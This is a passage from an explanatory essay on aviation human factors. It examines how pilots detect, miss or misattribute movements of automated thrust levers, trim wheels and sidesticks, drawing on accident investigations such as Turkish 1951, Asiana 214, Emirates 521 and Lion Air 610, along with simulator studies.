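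In *Engine Thrust Control* (2026), the European regulator EASA accepted a single lever for both engines on large rear-engined aeroplanes, with back-up knobs for use after an engine failure. Pilots of such an aircraft could never see the levers split, as the levers on flight 182 did. The manufacturer must also show that the autothrust works without limitation if the lever jams. A 737's autothrottle could not meet that condition, because it works through the levers.

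## Levers in the expected place for the wrong reason

On an aircraft with moving thrust levers, levers at idle normally mean the engines are at idle or on their way there. The position doesn't show which mode put the levers there, and the mode determines whether they will come forward again if the aircraft gets too slow.

| Mode on the annunciator | Why the levers are at idle | If the speed falls below the selected value |
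|---|---|---|
| MCP SPD, Boeing 737 | The aircraft needs no more thrust to reach or hold the selected speed | The autothrottle advances them |
| RETARD in a descent, 737 | The autopilot is controlling speed with pitch | The autothrottle, by then in a mode called ARM, still protects the speed |
| RETARD at landing, 737 | The aircraft should be about to touch down | They stay at idle |
| HOLD, Boeing 777 | The motors have disengaged and the levers stay where the pilot left them | They stay at idle |
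| IDLE at landing, 777 | The autothrottle has closed them for touchdown | They stay at idle |

While an aircraft is slowing down, the thrust levers look the same in all five modes. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations does not change the odds between them. A pilot who wants idle thrust and sees the levers close therefore learns nothing about which mode closed them, although the movement may feel like confirmation.

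### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in cloud. The captain was instructing a first officer who was making his seventeenth passenger flight on the type. A third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The left-hand altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet, but it didn't flag the reading as faulty. The autothrottle would have switched to the right-hand altimeter only if the left-hand one had flagged a fault. The autopilot in use took its height from the right-hand altimeter, which was working.

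Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close to the runway and above the glide path, the radio beam that slopes down to the runway. The crew had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, so they selected a descent mode that holds a fixed vertical speed. Normally the autothrottle would have held the selected speed, in a mode labelled MCP SPD.

The autothrottle went into its landing mode. This mode engages only when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, a speed mode is active, and the autopilot is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The false height and the flaps had already met their conditions. When the crew selected vertical speed, the autopilot stopped holding 2,000 feet, which met the last condition. The thrust levers closed a second later.

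| Local time | Height | Speed | Selected speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:14 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | 160 knots | Levers start to close |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | 160 knots | Aircraft joins the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | 160 knots, then 144 | Crew select landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
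| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | 144 knots | Stall warning |

Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, argues that the first 70 seconds looked exactly as the crew intended. A 737-800 does not easily slow down and descend at the same time, and only idle thrust would do both here. The levers moved to idle when the crew wanted idle, and the aircraft slowed. By the Board's count, about 75 seconds passed before anything looked abnormal.

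The annunciator displayed RETARD, a word the 737 displays for two modes. The descent mode changes to ARM, which lets the pilots move the levers by hand. The landing mode pulls the levers back to idle if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. The first officer had properly used the descent mode about five minutes earlier, so the crew had already seen the levers at idle with nothing wrong.

A pilot who knew the system in detail could have spotted the error, because selecting vertical speed should have brought up MCP SPD, not either kind of RETARD. Dekker thinks a pilot on his seventeenth flight was unlikely to have that knowledge ready.

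The crew knew about the altimeter fault. A landing gear warning had sounded at about 8,000 feet, where it made no sense, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". But even the captain, with almost 11,000 hours on 737s, could not have learned from Boeing's manuals that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter when the right autopilot was flying. The manuals implied that using the right autopilot kept the automation clear of a fault on the left.

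### Noticing that nothing has happened

After 10:25:23, the evidence of error consisted of things that did not happen. The aircraft didn't stop slowing down, and the autothrottle didn't change mode. In a part of the report headed "Moving thrust levers", Dekker includes the levers in this evidence because they should have advanced as the speed approached 144 knots but stayed at idle.

He cites research showing that people monitoring a changing process are poor at detecting when an expected change doesn't happen. When a lever fails to advance, there is no cue to alert the pilot, who can notice the failure only by predicting the movement and then checking for it.

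It is also unclear when the prediction should have failed. The Dutch Safety Board puts it at about 60 seconds after the aircraft left 2,000 feet, shortly after the crew selected landing flaps, because the extra drag normally calls for more thrust. Dekker says a pilot could not have expected any lever movement for the first 70 seconds. On the Board's account, the levers' failure to advance was a cue some seconds before the speed fell below its target, but on Dekker's the two cues arrived at about the same time.

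Suppose, for illustration, that this fault occurs on one approach in 10,000, and that the levers are still at idle at 130 knots, well below the selected 144, on only one normal approach in 1,000. When the levers first close, the odds of the fault remain about 1 to 10,000, because the levers also close on a normal approach. If they are still at idle at 130 knots, the odds rise to about 1 to 10, a thousandfold increase even though the levers haven't moved. The pilot can add thrust without knowing the cause, because an aircraft that far below its selected speed needs it either way.

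Dekker doubts that the first officer knew where the levers should have been. Even experienced pilots may not learn this, because the autothrottle normally sets the thrust. Dekker quotes a pilot with about 12 years on automated aircraft: "Using autothrottles causes you not to know basic power settings."

The annunciator was an unreliable backup. In an eye-tracking study that Dekker cites, Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) found that pilots didn't look at it during 45 per cent of expected automatic mode changes and 62 per cent of unexpected ones. Even a pilot who looks sees only a word for the current state. RETARD describes what the levers have just done but doesn't indicate whether they will advance later.

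The stall warning sounded at 10:25:47. The first officer pushed the levers a little over halfway forward, then apparently stopped when the captain called that he was taking over. The autothrottle pulled them back to idle in about a second. One of the pilots disconnected it, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds and did not go fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

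Simulator tests showed that applying full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved the flight. The crew pushed the levers without first disconnecting the autothrottle, which the Dutch Safety Board takes as a sign of how badly the automation had surprised them. They probably thought they were in a mode where the levers would stay where a pilot put them.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

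The automation on the Turkish flight closed the thrust levers in response to false data. At San Francisco on 6 July 2013, a pilot closed the levers himself, and the automation worked as Boeing had designed it to.

The Asiana Boeing 777 was too high on its approach on a clear day, with the runway's glide path transmitter out of service. The pilot flying, a captain new to the type, selected "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew have selected, and they had already selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the approach. The autothrottle therefore pushed the levers forward and the aircraft began to climb.

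The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD. Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that HOLD disengages the servo motors so that a pilot can adjust the thrust temporarily without switching the autothrottle off.

The levers then stayed at idle for 70 seconds as the aircraft descended from 1,500 to 86 feet and slowed from 169 to 109 knots. The pilot had some reason to trust that the autothrottle would intervene. The 777 has a feature that engages an inactive autothrottle when the speed stays too low for one second, but it doesn't work in HOLD mode. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold was 124 knots, 8 below the reference speed of 132.

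The Asiana crew nearly restored automatic speed control without meaning to. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the board meeting on the crash, explains that with the autopilot off, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode if both pilots' flight directors are off at the same time. The pilots switched both off, but one was back on before the other went off. If both had been off together, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The levers would have looked the same at the moment of switching, then moved forward on their own.

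None of the three pilots in the cockpit could later remember where the levers had been in the last minutes. Like them, many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed misunderstood HOLD and didn't know that the autothrottle could go dormant. Informa Markets reports that experienced pilots called this the "FLCH trap". One Asiana instructor had met the problem on several approaches and taught his students about it, including the pilot flying that day. Cox reports that the airline never added the warning to its manuals.

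The pilot had deliberately set the levers to idle and had a reason to leave them there while the aircraft was above the glide path. That reason no longer applied once the aircraft came down to the glide path, but the levers stayed at idle.

### Emirates flight 521

On 3 August 2016, a pilot of an Emirates Boeing 777 landing at Dubai commanded the thrust levers to move, but they didn't. The aircraft, with 300 people on board, had floated along the runway in a shifting wind while the autothrottle held the levers at idle for landing. The wheels first touched about 1,100 metres past the start of the runway, and an automated voice warned of a long landing. The captain decided to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around.

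He pressed the go-around switch, which is on the thrust levers and normally makes the autothrottle advance them. On the 777, the switch has no effect once the wheels have touched down. The aircraft had enough speed to lift off again, so the first part of the manoeuvre went as expected. The crew partly retracted the flaps and selected the landing gear up.

According to the final report of the United Arab Emirates' General Civil Aviation Authority, the thrust levers stayed at idle until three seconds before the aircraft fell back onto the runway. When the pilots pushed them forward, the aircraft had been airborne for about 12 seconds and had reached only about 85 feet. Everyone on board escaped, but a firefighter died. The investigators found that the crew did not realize the autothrottle had left the levers at idle.

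### The same altimeter fault on other flights

Motionless levers alerted pilots in the Dutch simulator but not in these three accidents. Other crews also experienced the altimeter fault that brought down flight 1951, and their cases offer a way to examine the difference. The Dutch Safety Board describes two earlier cases on the same aircraft and four later ones on other 737s.

| Flight | What the aircraft was doing | Other cue | How long the landing mode lasted before the crew acted |
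|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow, 23 February 2009 | Passing 500 feet on approach | Autopilots disengaged | 4 seconds |
| Damascus, 24 February | Slowing from 209 knots to 155 | None reported | Up to 94 seconds |
| Amsterdam, 25 February (flight 1951) | Slowing and descending | Stall warning | 93 seconds |
| Sydney, 7 April | Steady approach | Autopilots disengaged | Under 10 seconds |
| Amsterdam, 10 April | Steady approach | False height on the left display | 8 seconds |
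| Calgary, 12 July | Steady approach, flown by hand | Pilot felt the levers move | Under 10 seconds |
| Salzburg, 28 September | Steady approach | Autopilots disengaged | Under 10 seconds |

A steady approach needs some thrust, so the levers' movement to idle was wrong from the start. The crews on the four later flights took control of the levers before the aircraft was more than 4 knots too slow. At Damascus, as on flight 1951, the crew wanted to slow down. The landing mode stayed active for a minute and a half and the speed fell 16 knots too low, but at about 1,400 feet the crew still had time to recover.

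This pattern supports expectation as the explanation, but other factors could also account for it. On three of the five quick flights, the autopilots also disengaged, which would have alerted the pilots regardless of the levers. The four later crews may have known about the fault, because Boeing sent a notice about the crash to every 737 operator on 4 March. The April flight at Amsterdam is the best comparison, since it had one autopilot engaged and the Board reports no disconnection, but it also came after the notice.

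### Expectation, workload and where the hands were

The simulator pilots knew roughly when a lever should move. The crew of flight 1951 expected the levers to advance at some later point, and they postponed that point by selecting a lower speed at about 800 feet. The Asiana pilot did not expect the levers to move at any particular moment.

Emirates 521 doesn't fit this account. The captain had pressed a switch that should have moved the levers at once, and the simulator pilots did well in a similar situation. Workload is the more likely explanation. In a few seconds the crew had to raise the nose, change the flaps, retract the landing gear and answer air traffic control. The aircraft was also climbing at first, and the crew could easily have taken that as proof that the switch had worked.

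Workload probably mattered in the other accidents too. Dekker counts 80 seconds on flight 1951 from the selection of vertical speed to the end of the landing checklist, including the call to the tower. The captain may have been holding the checklist, a large laminated card, in front of his own speed display. While the speed was dropping below its target, the pilots were going through the checklist and the observer was telling the cabin crew to sit down. Busy pilots still notice some things, as the crews who lost their autopilots close to the ground did, but they are less likely to look for a movement that hasn't happened.

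Hand position is the weakest explanation. Dekker thinks the first officer of flight 1951 may well have had a hand on the levers. The Asiana pilot had pulled them to idle himself, and the Emirates captain had to reach for them to press the switch. A lever that should be advancing but isn't feels the same as one that belongs at idle. The Calgary pilot's hand helped him because he felt the levers move backwards. The Delft pilots who held the column had a similar advantage, since it was moving under their hands.

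No experiment has separated these three explanations, and three accidents aren't enough to separate them. A simulator study would have to vary how precisely pilots expect a movement while keeping their workload the same. For now, a precise expectation seems to help pilots notice a still lever, and a heavy workload seems able to cancel that benefit.

### The speed was on the display

Another view is that focusing on levers and modes distracts from a simpler failure. Every pilot in these aircraft had a working airspeed display in front of them, but nobody acted on it in time.

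The official findings largely support this. The Dutch Safety Board blamed a failure to monitor airspeed and pitch, as well as the altimeter fault and the mishandled recovery. As flight 1951 slowed, its nose rose well above the normal attitude. The box around the speed reading turned amber and began to flash nine seconds before the stall warning. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) puts these signs under the heading "Unheeded Warnings". The NTSB included inadequate airspeed monitoring in the probable cause of the Asiana accident, and the Emirates investigators found that the crew hadn't scanned their instruments effectively.

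Boeing took the same position at the Asiana hearing. Bob Myers, its chief engineer for flight deck engineering, testified that "there's no more critical flight parameters than glide path and airspeed" (Los Angeles Times, *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*). A pilot can see that an aircraft is too slow and add thrust without understanding HOLD. Cox points out that the Asiana crew had 28 seconds between the speed falling below target and someone pushing the levers forward.

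Dekker objects to the usual advice that crews should trust the machine less and watch it harder. He cites research for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in which people were poor at detecting failures in consistently reliable automation, even after a catastrophic failure, and training made no significant difference. This advice would also leave the 737's autothrottle dependent on a single altimeter.

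His objection is a strong argument about prevention, because pilots who rarely see an autothrottle fail will go on neglecting to check it, but it explains what went wrong less well. It is hard to see that a lever hasn't moved, but that difficulty applies only partly to an airspeed display, which was changing by about 1.5 knots a second on flight 1951. Dekker treats the falling speed as a non-event because it carried on as before, which is fair for the period before it passed 144 knots. After that, the pilots could compare the reading with a target they had just selected, without having to predict when the levers should move.

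A glance at the airspeed would not always have revealed the problem, however. When the Asiana aircraft passed 500 feet, where the airline required the approach to be stable, it was flying at exactly its target speed of 137 knots. Its engines were at 24 per cent of their reference fan speed and should have been at about 56 per cent, according to Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*. The thrust levers were at idle, so the airspeed was about to fall below the target.

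## Crediting a movement to the wrong system

Misattribution means crediting a control's movement to the wrong system or person. Pilots sometimes correctly conclude that automation is moving a control but identify the wrong system. This doesn't always cause harm. In October 2018, a Lion Air captain misidentified the system that was turning the trim wheels of his Boeing 737 MAX and still landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft saw the same movement, and all 189 people on board died.

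### Two systems that turn the trim wheels

A 737's trim wheels often turn by themselves while a pilot is flying by hand. The usual cause is the speed trim system, which trims the nose up to slow the aircraft when it speeds up and trims the nose down when it slows. This happens on ordinary flights, so a 737 pilot has no reason to treat every unprompted turn of the wheel as a fault.

On the MAX, Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too large. MCAS countered the engines' effect by trimming the nose down. It operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle-of-attack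 reading from a single sensor was above a threshold. Pilots could stop it with their thumb switches, but it trimmed the nose down again if the reading was still high five seconds later.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of the Indonesian investigators, notes that neither the flight manual nor crew training included MCAS.

### The flight from Denpasar

On 28 October 2018, after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test didn't reveal.

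That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose came up and continued for the whole flight. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes. Fehrm (2018), in *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*, reports that the captain compared his instruments with the standby set, decided that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

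This left the captain free to watch. He saw the aircraft repeatedly trimming nose down, and he saw that the first officer's trim switches stopped it each time. He then tried the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and the movement stopped. When he reconnected the motor, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut it out again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. (An off-duty pilot was also riding in the cockpit.)

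By switching the motor off, on and off again, the captain had shown that the unwanted trim came through the electric motor. This test couldn't identify which system was commanding the motor, because the switches cut off all of them.

The captain wrote in his report that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected the speed disagreement was the cause. This was the best explanation available given what he knew.

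| What the crew could observe or look up | Speed trim system | Classic trim runaway | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel turns with the autopilot off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Movement stops when the pilot trims | Yes | No | Yes |
| Movement starts again after a pause | Yes | No, it is continuous | Yes |
| Nose-down trim while gaining speed | Only if something is wrong | Possible | Yes |
| Described in the pilots' manuals | Yes | Yes | No |

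An aircraft normally gains speed after takeoff, so the speed trim system should have been trimming the nose up. The trim was moving the nose down instead, but a faulty speed signal could explain that, and the crew already knew that one of their speed readings was false. The movement fit a runaway less well. Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer Trim* (2018) defines a runaway as the stabiliser moving towards its mechanical stop without pilot control and without an intended function, but these pilots could stop the movement whenever they liked.

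MCAS matched every observation, but the captain couldn't consider it because he had never heard of it. His account was also more accurate than its wording suggests, because Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system.

If the captain's diagnosis did any harm, it did so after landing. KNKT lists two problems that the crew entered in the maintenance log, which were the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the pressure in the system that gives the column its artificial feel. The crew did not report the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. A captain who thinks bad speed data is causing the trim problem may see no need to report the trim as a separate fault. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. The tests passed, and the engineers released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. with the faulty sensor still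 installed.

### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft took off again about four hours later. This time the captain kept control while the first officer handled the checklists and the radio. The stick shaker and the disagreement alerts returned. About two minutes into the flight the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS then trimmed nose down for ten seconds, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8 (a lower number means more nose-down trim).

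The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for the flaps again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, but the flight recorder logged more automatic nose-down trim, mostly in bursts of one or two seconds. These presumably came from the speed trim system. If so, two systems had turned the same trim wheels in the same direction within about a minute, MCAS because of a false reading and the speed trim system as part of its normal operation.

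The flaps came in again about two and a half minutes later, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS restarted. It trimmed the nose down 21 times over the next five minutes. The pilots countered it every time with their trim switches, and the recorded trim settings stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. Nothing in KNKT's account of the recording suggests that he explained how much he had been trimming. In the last minute, the automation trimmed nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed nose up for about 10. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling back on the column with 93 pounds of force shortly before the aircraft hit the sea.

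Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The investigators attributed the crew's difficulties to the number of alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the many exchanges with air traffic control. The first officer couldn't find the checklist for unreliable airspeed at first, and spent several minutes reading it once he had. Controllers assigned seven headings in just over six minutes, a period that included the search and the reading. On the previous flight, one pilot had flown while the other watched the aircraft, but on this flight neither pilot had attention to spare for the wheel.

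A pilot also couldn't tell how much of the force on the column came from the trim. The nose-down trim made the column heavier, but Fehrm points out that a stall warning on the 737 also activates a system that stiffens it. The first officer on the Denpasar flight had complained that his column was too heavy to hold back.

If the crew of flight 610 had known about MCAS, they would have had another way to stop it. The captain had already stopped it once by asking for flaps, and a pilot who knew why that worked would have left the flaps extended.

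### What Boeing assumed pilots would recognise

Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it shouldn't. It classed this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise unintended trim from the movement of the trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force on the column. It also assumed that they would then treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway and use the cutout switches.

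A good argument for this assumption is that the same switches stop the motor whatever is commanding it, so a pilot only needs to recognise that the trim is running when it shouldn't be. The Denpasar crew did this even though they were wrong about the cause.

Boeing's pilots had also tested the hazard in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would, and the test pilots saw the wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would set off MCAS in a real failure, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or disagreement alerts.

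This omission is the core of the NTSB's criticism. On each of the two accident flights and the Denpasar flight, the bad sensor that caused the trim problem also set off several other alerts, and the crew had to identify the trim problem among them. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess how all the alerts that accompany a failure affect the pilots' response. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, described a gap between the certification assumptions and the crews' behaviour.

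Two of Boeing's assumptions also conflicted. Boeing expected pilots to relieve a heavy column at once by re-trimming, and to recognise a runaway because the trim was continuous. The captain of flight 610 re-trimmed every time, as Boeing expected, but each correction interrupted MCAS, so the trim never ran continuously for long or looked much like a runaway.

The next MAX crash happened even though pilots had been given better information. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS activation, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling back. The recorder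 showed two brief electric trim inputs later in the flight, which implies that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it needs both sensors to agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can also overcome it with the column.

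### When the autopilot lets go and when the autothrottle comes back

An operator can also credit a movement to automation that is no longer in control. On 23 March 1994 an Aeroflot Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong when the captain let his two children take turns in his seat. While his daughter held the control wheel, he turned the aircraft with the autopilot's heading selector so that she would seem to be flying it.

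His teenage son then pressed the wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. Russian investigators found that this force disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons while its other functions stayed on. A light came on, but no alarm sounded. The aircraft began banking right, and the boy was the first to ask why it was turning. The display projected a curved track ahead, and one of the pilots thought the autopilot was flying a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped path, when it was no longer controlling the bank. By the time the crew understood, the bank was too steep for an easy recovery, and the crash killed all 75 people on board.

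The crew of G-GMAC, the Gulfstream IV that ran off the runway at Teterboro in 2004, made the opposite mistake of believing the autothrottle was off when it was on. They had good reason to believe this, as Plane Crash Map's *G-GMAC accident description*, which reproduces the NTSB's factual report, records the autothrottle disconnect tone 57 seconds before touchdown. The autothrottle was accidentally re-engaged with a small paddle switch on the back of a thrust lever, and this displayed a message but produced no tone.

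The pilot noticed that he couldn't lift the levers that control reverse thrust, and he felt that the brakes weren't working properly. Both drew his attention away from the autothrottle and the advancing thrust levers. Reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, the panels that help slow the aircraft after landing, would not deploy unless the thrust levers were at idle. He pulled the emergency brake, and the aircraft left the runway and hit trees. All nine people on board escaped unhurt.

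Albright (2015), a former Gulfstream IV pilot, argues that the pilot had a hand on the thrust levers, should have felt them move, and should have snapped them back to idle without waiting to work out the cause. Pulling them back with 15 to 32 pounds of force would have disconnected the autothrottle. However, investigators found in a simulator that pulling *up* on the reverse levers, as the crew were doing, didn't push the thrust levers back hard enough to disconnect it. The pilot's hand was also busy with a different lever while the thrust levers crept forward. According to AIN's *Final Report* (2006), the NTSB listed the missing tone and the lack of guards on the paddle switches as factors.

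### Disconnecting the autopilot or fighting it

The Gulfstream pilot could have acted correctly without a diagnosis by pulling the levers back. The Piper Malibu simulations that included the hard-to-diagnose pitch drift also show how often pilots take that kind of direct action. In the first of these FAA studies, reported in *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) told 29 pilots that the research was about using autopilots in routine flying, then introduced faults about 15 minutes apart.

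| Fault | Disconnected at once | Average time | Overrode by hand first | Average time to disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll past the selected bank, 6° per second | 18 pilots | 5.9 s | 10 pilots | 26.3 s |
| Slow roll, 1° per second | 16 pilots | 11.7 s | 13 pilots | 37.5 s |
| Slow pitch drift, 0.2° per second | 12 pilots | 17.7 s | 17 pilots | 46.2 s |

(The averages leave out a few extreme times and the pilots who never disconnected.)

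As the faults became subtler, fewer pilots disconnected the autopilot immediately and more tried to overpower it. Certification tests at the time, twenty years before MCAS, usually allowed pilots four seconds to detect and respond to an obvious fault. Even with the fast roll, the pilots who disconnected immediately took longer than that on average.

Fighting the autopilot can also make the problem worse. If a pilot holds the column against the autopilot for more than several seconds, the autopilot may respond by trimming the other way. The column then takes more force to hold, and the pilot may mistake this for a growing fault when the pilot's own force on the column is causing it. Beringer and Harris cite China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The captain kept trying to push the nose down while the autopilot, in go-around mode, trimmed it up.

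A fourth fault made the trim motor run nose up. Most pilots acted fairly quickly, after 10.5 seconds on average, and usually began by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, although the autopilot wasn't causing the movement. The button stopped the trim only while the pilot held it down. To stop it for good, pilots had to pull the trim motor's circuit breaker, which took 35.4 seconds on average. Only three pilots responded ideally, by holding the button and then pulling the breaker.

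In a second study, the researchers made the trim run nose *down*, and 13 of 24 pilots failed to recover. The researchers froze the simulator when these pilots exceeded the speed limit or were about to hit the ground. In one typical case, the nose went from 2.6 degrees up to 18.3 degrees down in under seven seconds. A warning tone made little apparent difference, since seven of the 13 had one and six did not.

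The simulation was harder than a real Malibu in one respect. The real autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but the simulated one stayed on and masked the early trim movement by holding the nose level with the elevator. Some other autopilots could do the same. The researchers also didn't measure what pilots believed the source was, so we can't tell from the times whether pilots were slow to diagnose the problem or slow to act.

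A wrong diagnosis may have contributed to the crash of a Beechcraft Bonanza near Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The pilot told controllers that he couldn't turn off the autopilot and was struggling with the aircraft. Controllers guided him to an approach 45 minutes later, and he crashed during it. Investigators found the trim fully nose down, a setting that required about 45 pounds of pull to hold level flight. Beringer and Harris think he had probably disconnected the autopilot successfully. If so, he was trying to switch off a system that was already off, while the trim pulling the nose down went uncorrected.

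### When the right action needs the right attribution

The Bonanza pilot and the captain from Denpasar both blamed the wrong system, but only the captain's remedy covered every possible source of the movement. Designers can build in such a remedy. Plane & Pilot's *Automation In Aircraft Can Kill* describes a modern light-aircraft system in which one button on the yoke interrupts both the autopilot and the electric trim. The pilot grips the yoke, holds the button down and pulls the autopilot's circuit breaker. Flying's *Automation Misbehavior* likewise gives a single first action for both trim and autopilot runaways, but warns that pilots under pressure can confuse the switches.

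That warning matters because an operator can diagnose a fault correctly and still take the wrong action. The ATSB's *Pitch trim runaway highlights the importance of pitch trim system training*, from Australia's transport safety bureau, describes a Pilatus PC-12 whose trim ran away. The pilot selected the flap interrupt switch instead of the similar trim interrupt switch close to it. He then pulled the correct circuit breaker, but the trim had already reached its nose-down limit.

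Even with a shared remedy, the pilot must still decide that the movement is abnormal, which is why attribution mattered on the MAX. A pilot who credits a turning trim wheel to the speed trim system doing its normal job has no reason to reach for the cutout switches. The Denpasar captain named the wrong system, but he correctly judged the movement abnormal because he noticed its direction.

The source of a movement also matters once the immediate danger is over, because the pilot has to decide what to switch back on. The Denpasar captain tested this while his first officer had the aircraft under control, and he could reverse the test in a second. On Ethiopian 302, reconnecting the motor let MCAS act on an aircraft that was already badly out of trim.

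Engineers need to identify the cause of a movement more exactly than pilots do. The Denpasar crew could land safely knowing only that the electric trim was causing the trouble, but the engineers in Jakarta had to trace it to the angle-of-attack sensor to repair the aircraft. Even a log entry that correctly named MCAS would not have identified the sensor.

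## Sidesticks that do not move, and sticks built to move again

The Lion Air crews could see a trim wheel turning but had to work out what was turning it. In an Airbus A320 on autopilot, the sidesticks and thrust levers stay still, so a pilot has much less to read or misread. A drifting column alerted most of the Delft pilots to ice, but A320 pilots would have no such cue.

### What a passive stick leaves out

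A passive stick hides the autopilot's inputs, and on an A320 it also hides corrections that the flight computers make while the pilot flies by hand. Moving the stick sideways normally commands a rate of roll, and letting it centre commands a rate of zero. If something then pushes a wing down, the computers move the ailerons to counter it without any input from the pilot. An A320 pilot hand-flying in ice with a centred stick would therefore not feel the growing force that the NTSB wanted turboprop pilots to notice. Back-driving the stick to match the autopilot wouldn't help, because the autopilot would be off.

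The other pilot's inputs are hidden too. The sticks sit on the outer sides of the cockpit, travel only a short way and are not linked. Wolfert (2024) explains in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring’s Performance* that the computers add the two inputs, up to the equivalent of one stick at full travel. If one pilot pushes fully forward and the other pulls fully back, the sum is zero. A voice calls "dual input", unless a more urgent warning is sounding, and either pilot can cut out the other's stick by pressing a button.

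The third loss is the force that signals an approaching limit. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier when the pilot goes past a limit such as the maximum bank angle, though the pilot can still overcome the added force. A passive stick's springs resist the same way whatever the aircraft is doing. The A320's computers normally keep the aircraft within its limits, so the pilot doesn't need a warning force. After some faults they no longer do this, but the stick feels the same as before, so the pilot has to learn about the change from the displays.

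Field and Harris (1998), in *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*, asked 157 airline pilots of fly-by-wire and conventional aircraft about these cues. The survey covered what pilots learn through feel, direct sight, peripheral vision and hearing. The answers suggested that the column's position gives useful early notice of pitch and roll, and that fly-by-wire pilots have fewer cues. Field and Harris concluded that removing cross-cockpit linkages may have degraded communication between the two pilots and between the pilot and the aircraft.

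The survey is good evidence that pilots believe they use a moving column. It can't show how often the column helps them catch a fault. Pilots who have flown with a moving column for years may also value it partly because they are used to it.

### Watching a pilot instead of an autopilot

Most experiments on sidesticks concern the other pilot's inputs, not the autopilot's. The two problems are similar for the person watching, because in both cases a motionless stick gives no sign of the command until the aircraft responds.

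In 1987, Summers and colleagues compared sidestick designs in a simulator without motion. When one pilot intervened to avoid a collision or abandon a landing, the pilot flying responded soonest if the sticks were linked. Pilots said the force conveyed urgency. Wolfert also cites the study as suggesting that pilots need back-driven controls to intervene in time when the automatic flight system fails. That would make it one of the few sidestick studies to bear directly on automation.

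Uehara and Niedermeier, in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, asked 12 pilots in an A320-like simulator at the German Aerospace Center to monitor five landings that a test pilot had recorded. The test pilot raised the nose too little or not at all before touchdown in two landings, raised it too far in two, and landed normally in one. Each participant saw every landing twice, once with a still stick and once with a stick that repeated the test pilot's movements. The participants held the stick loosely and took over below 50 feet if they thought it necessary.

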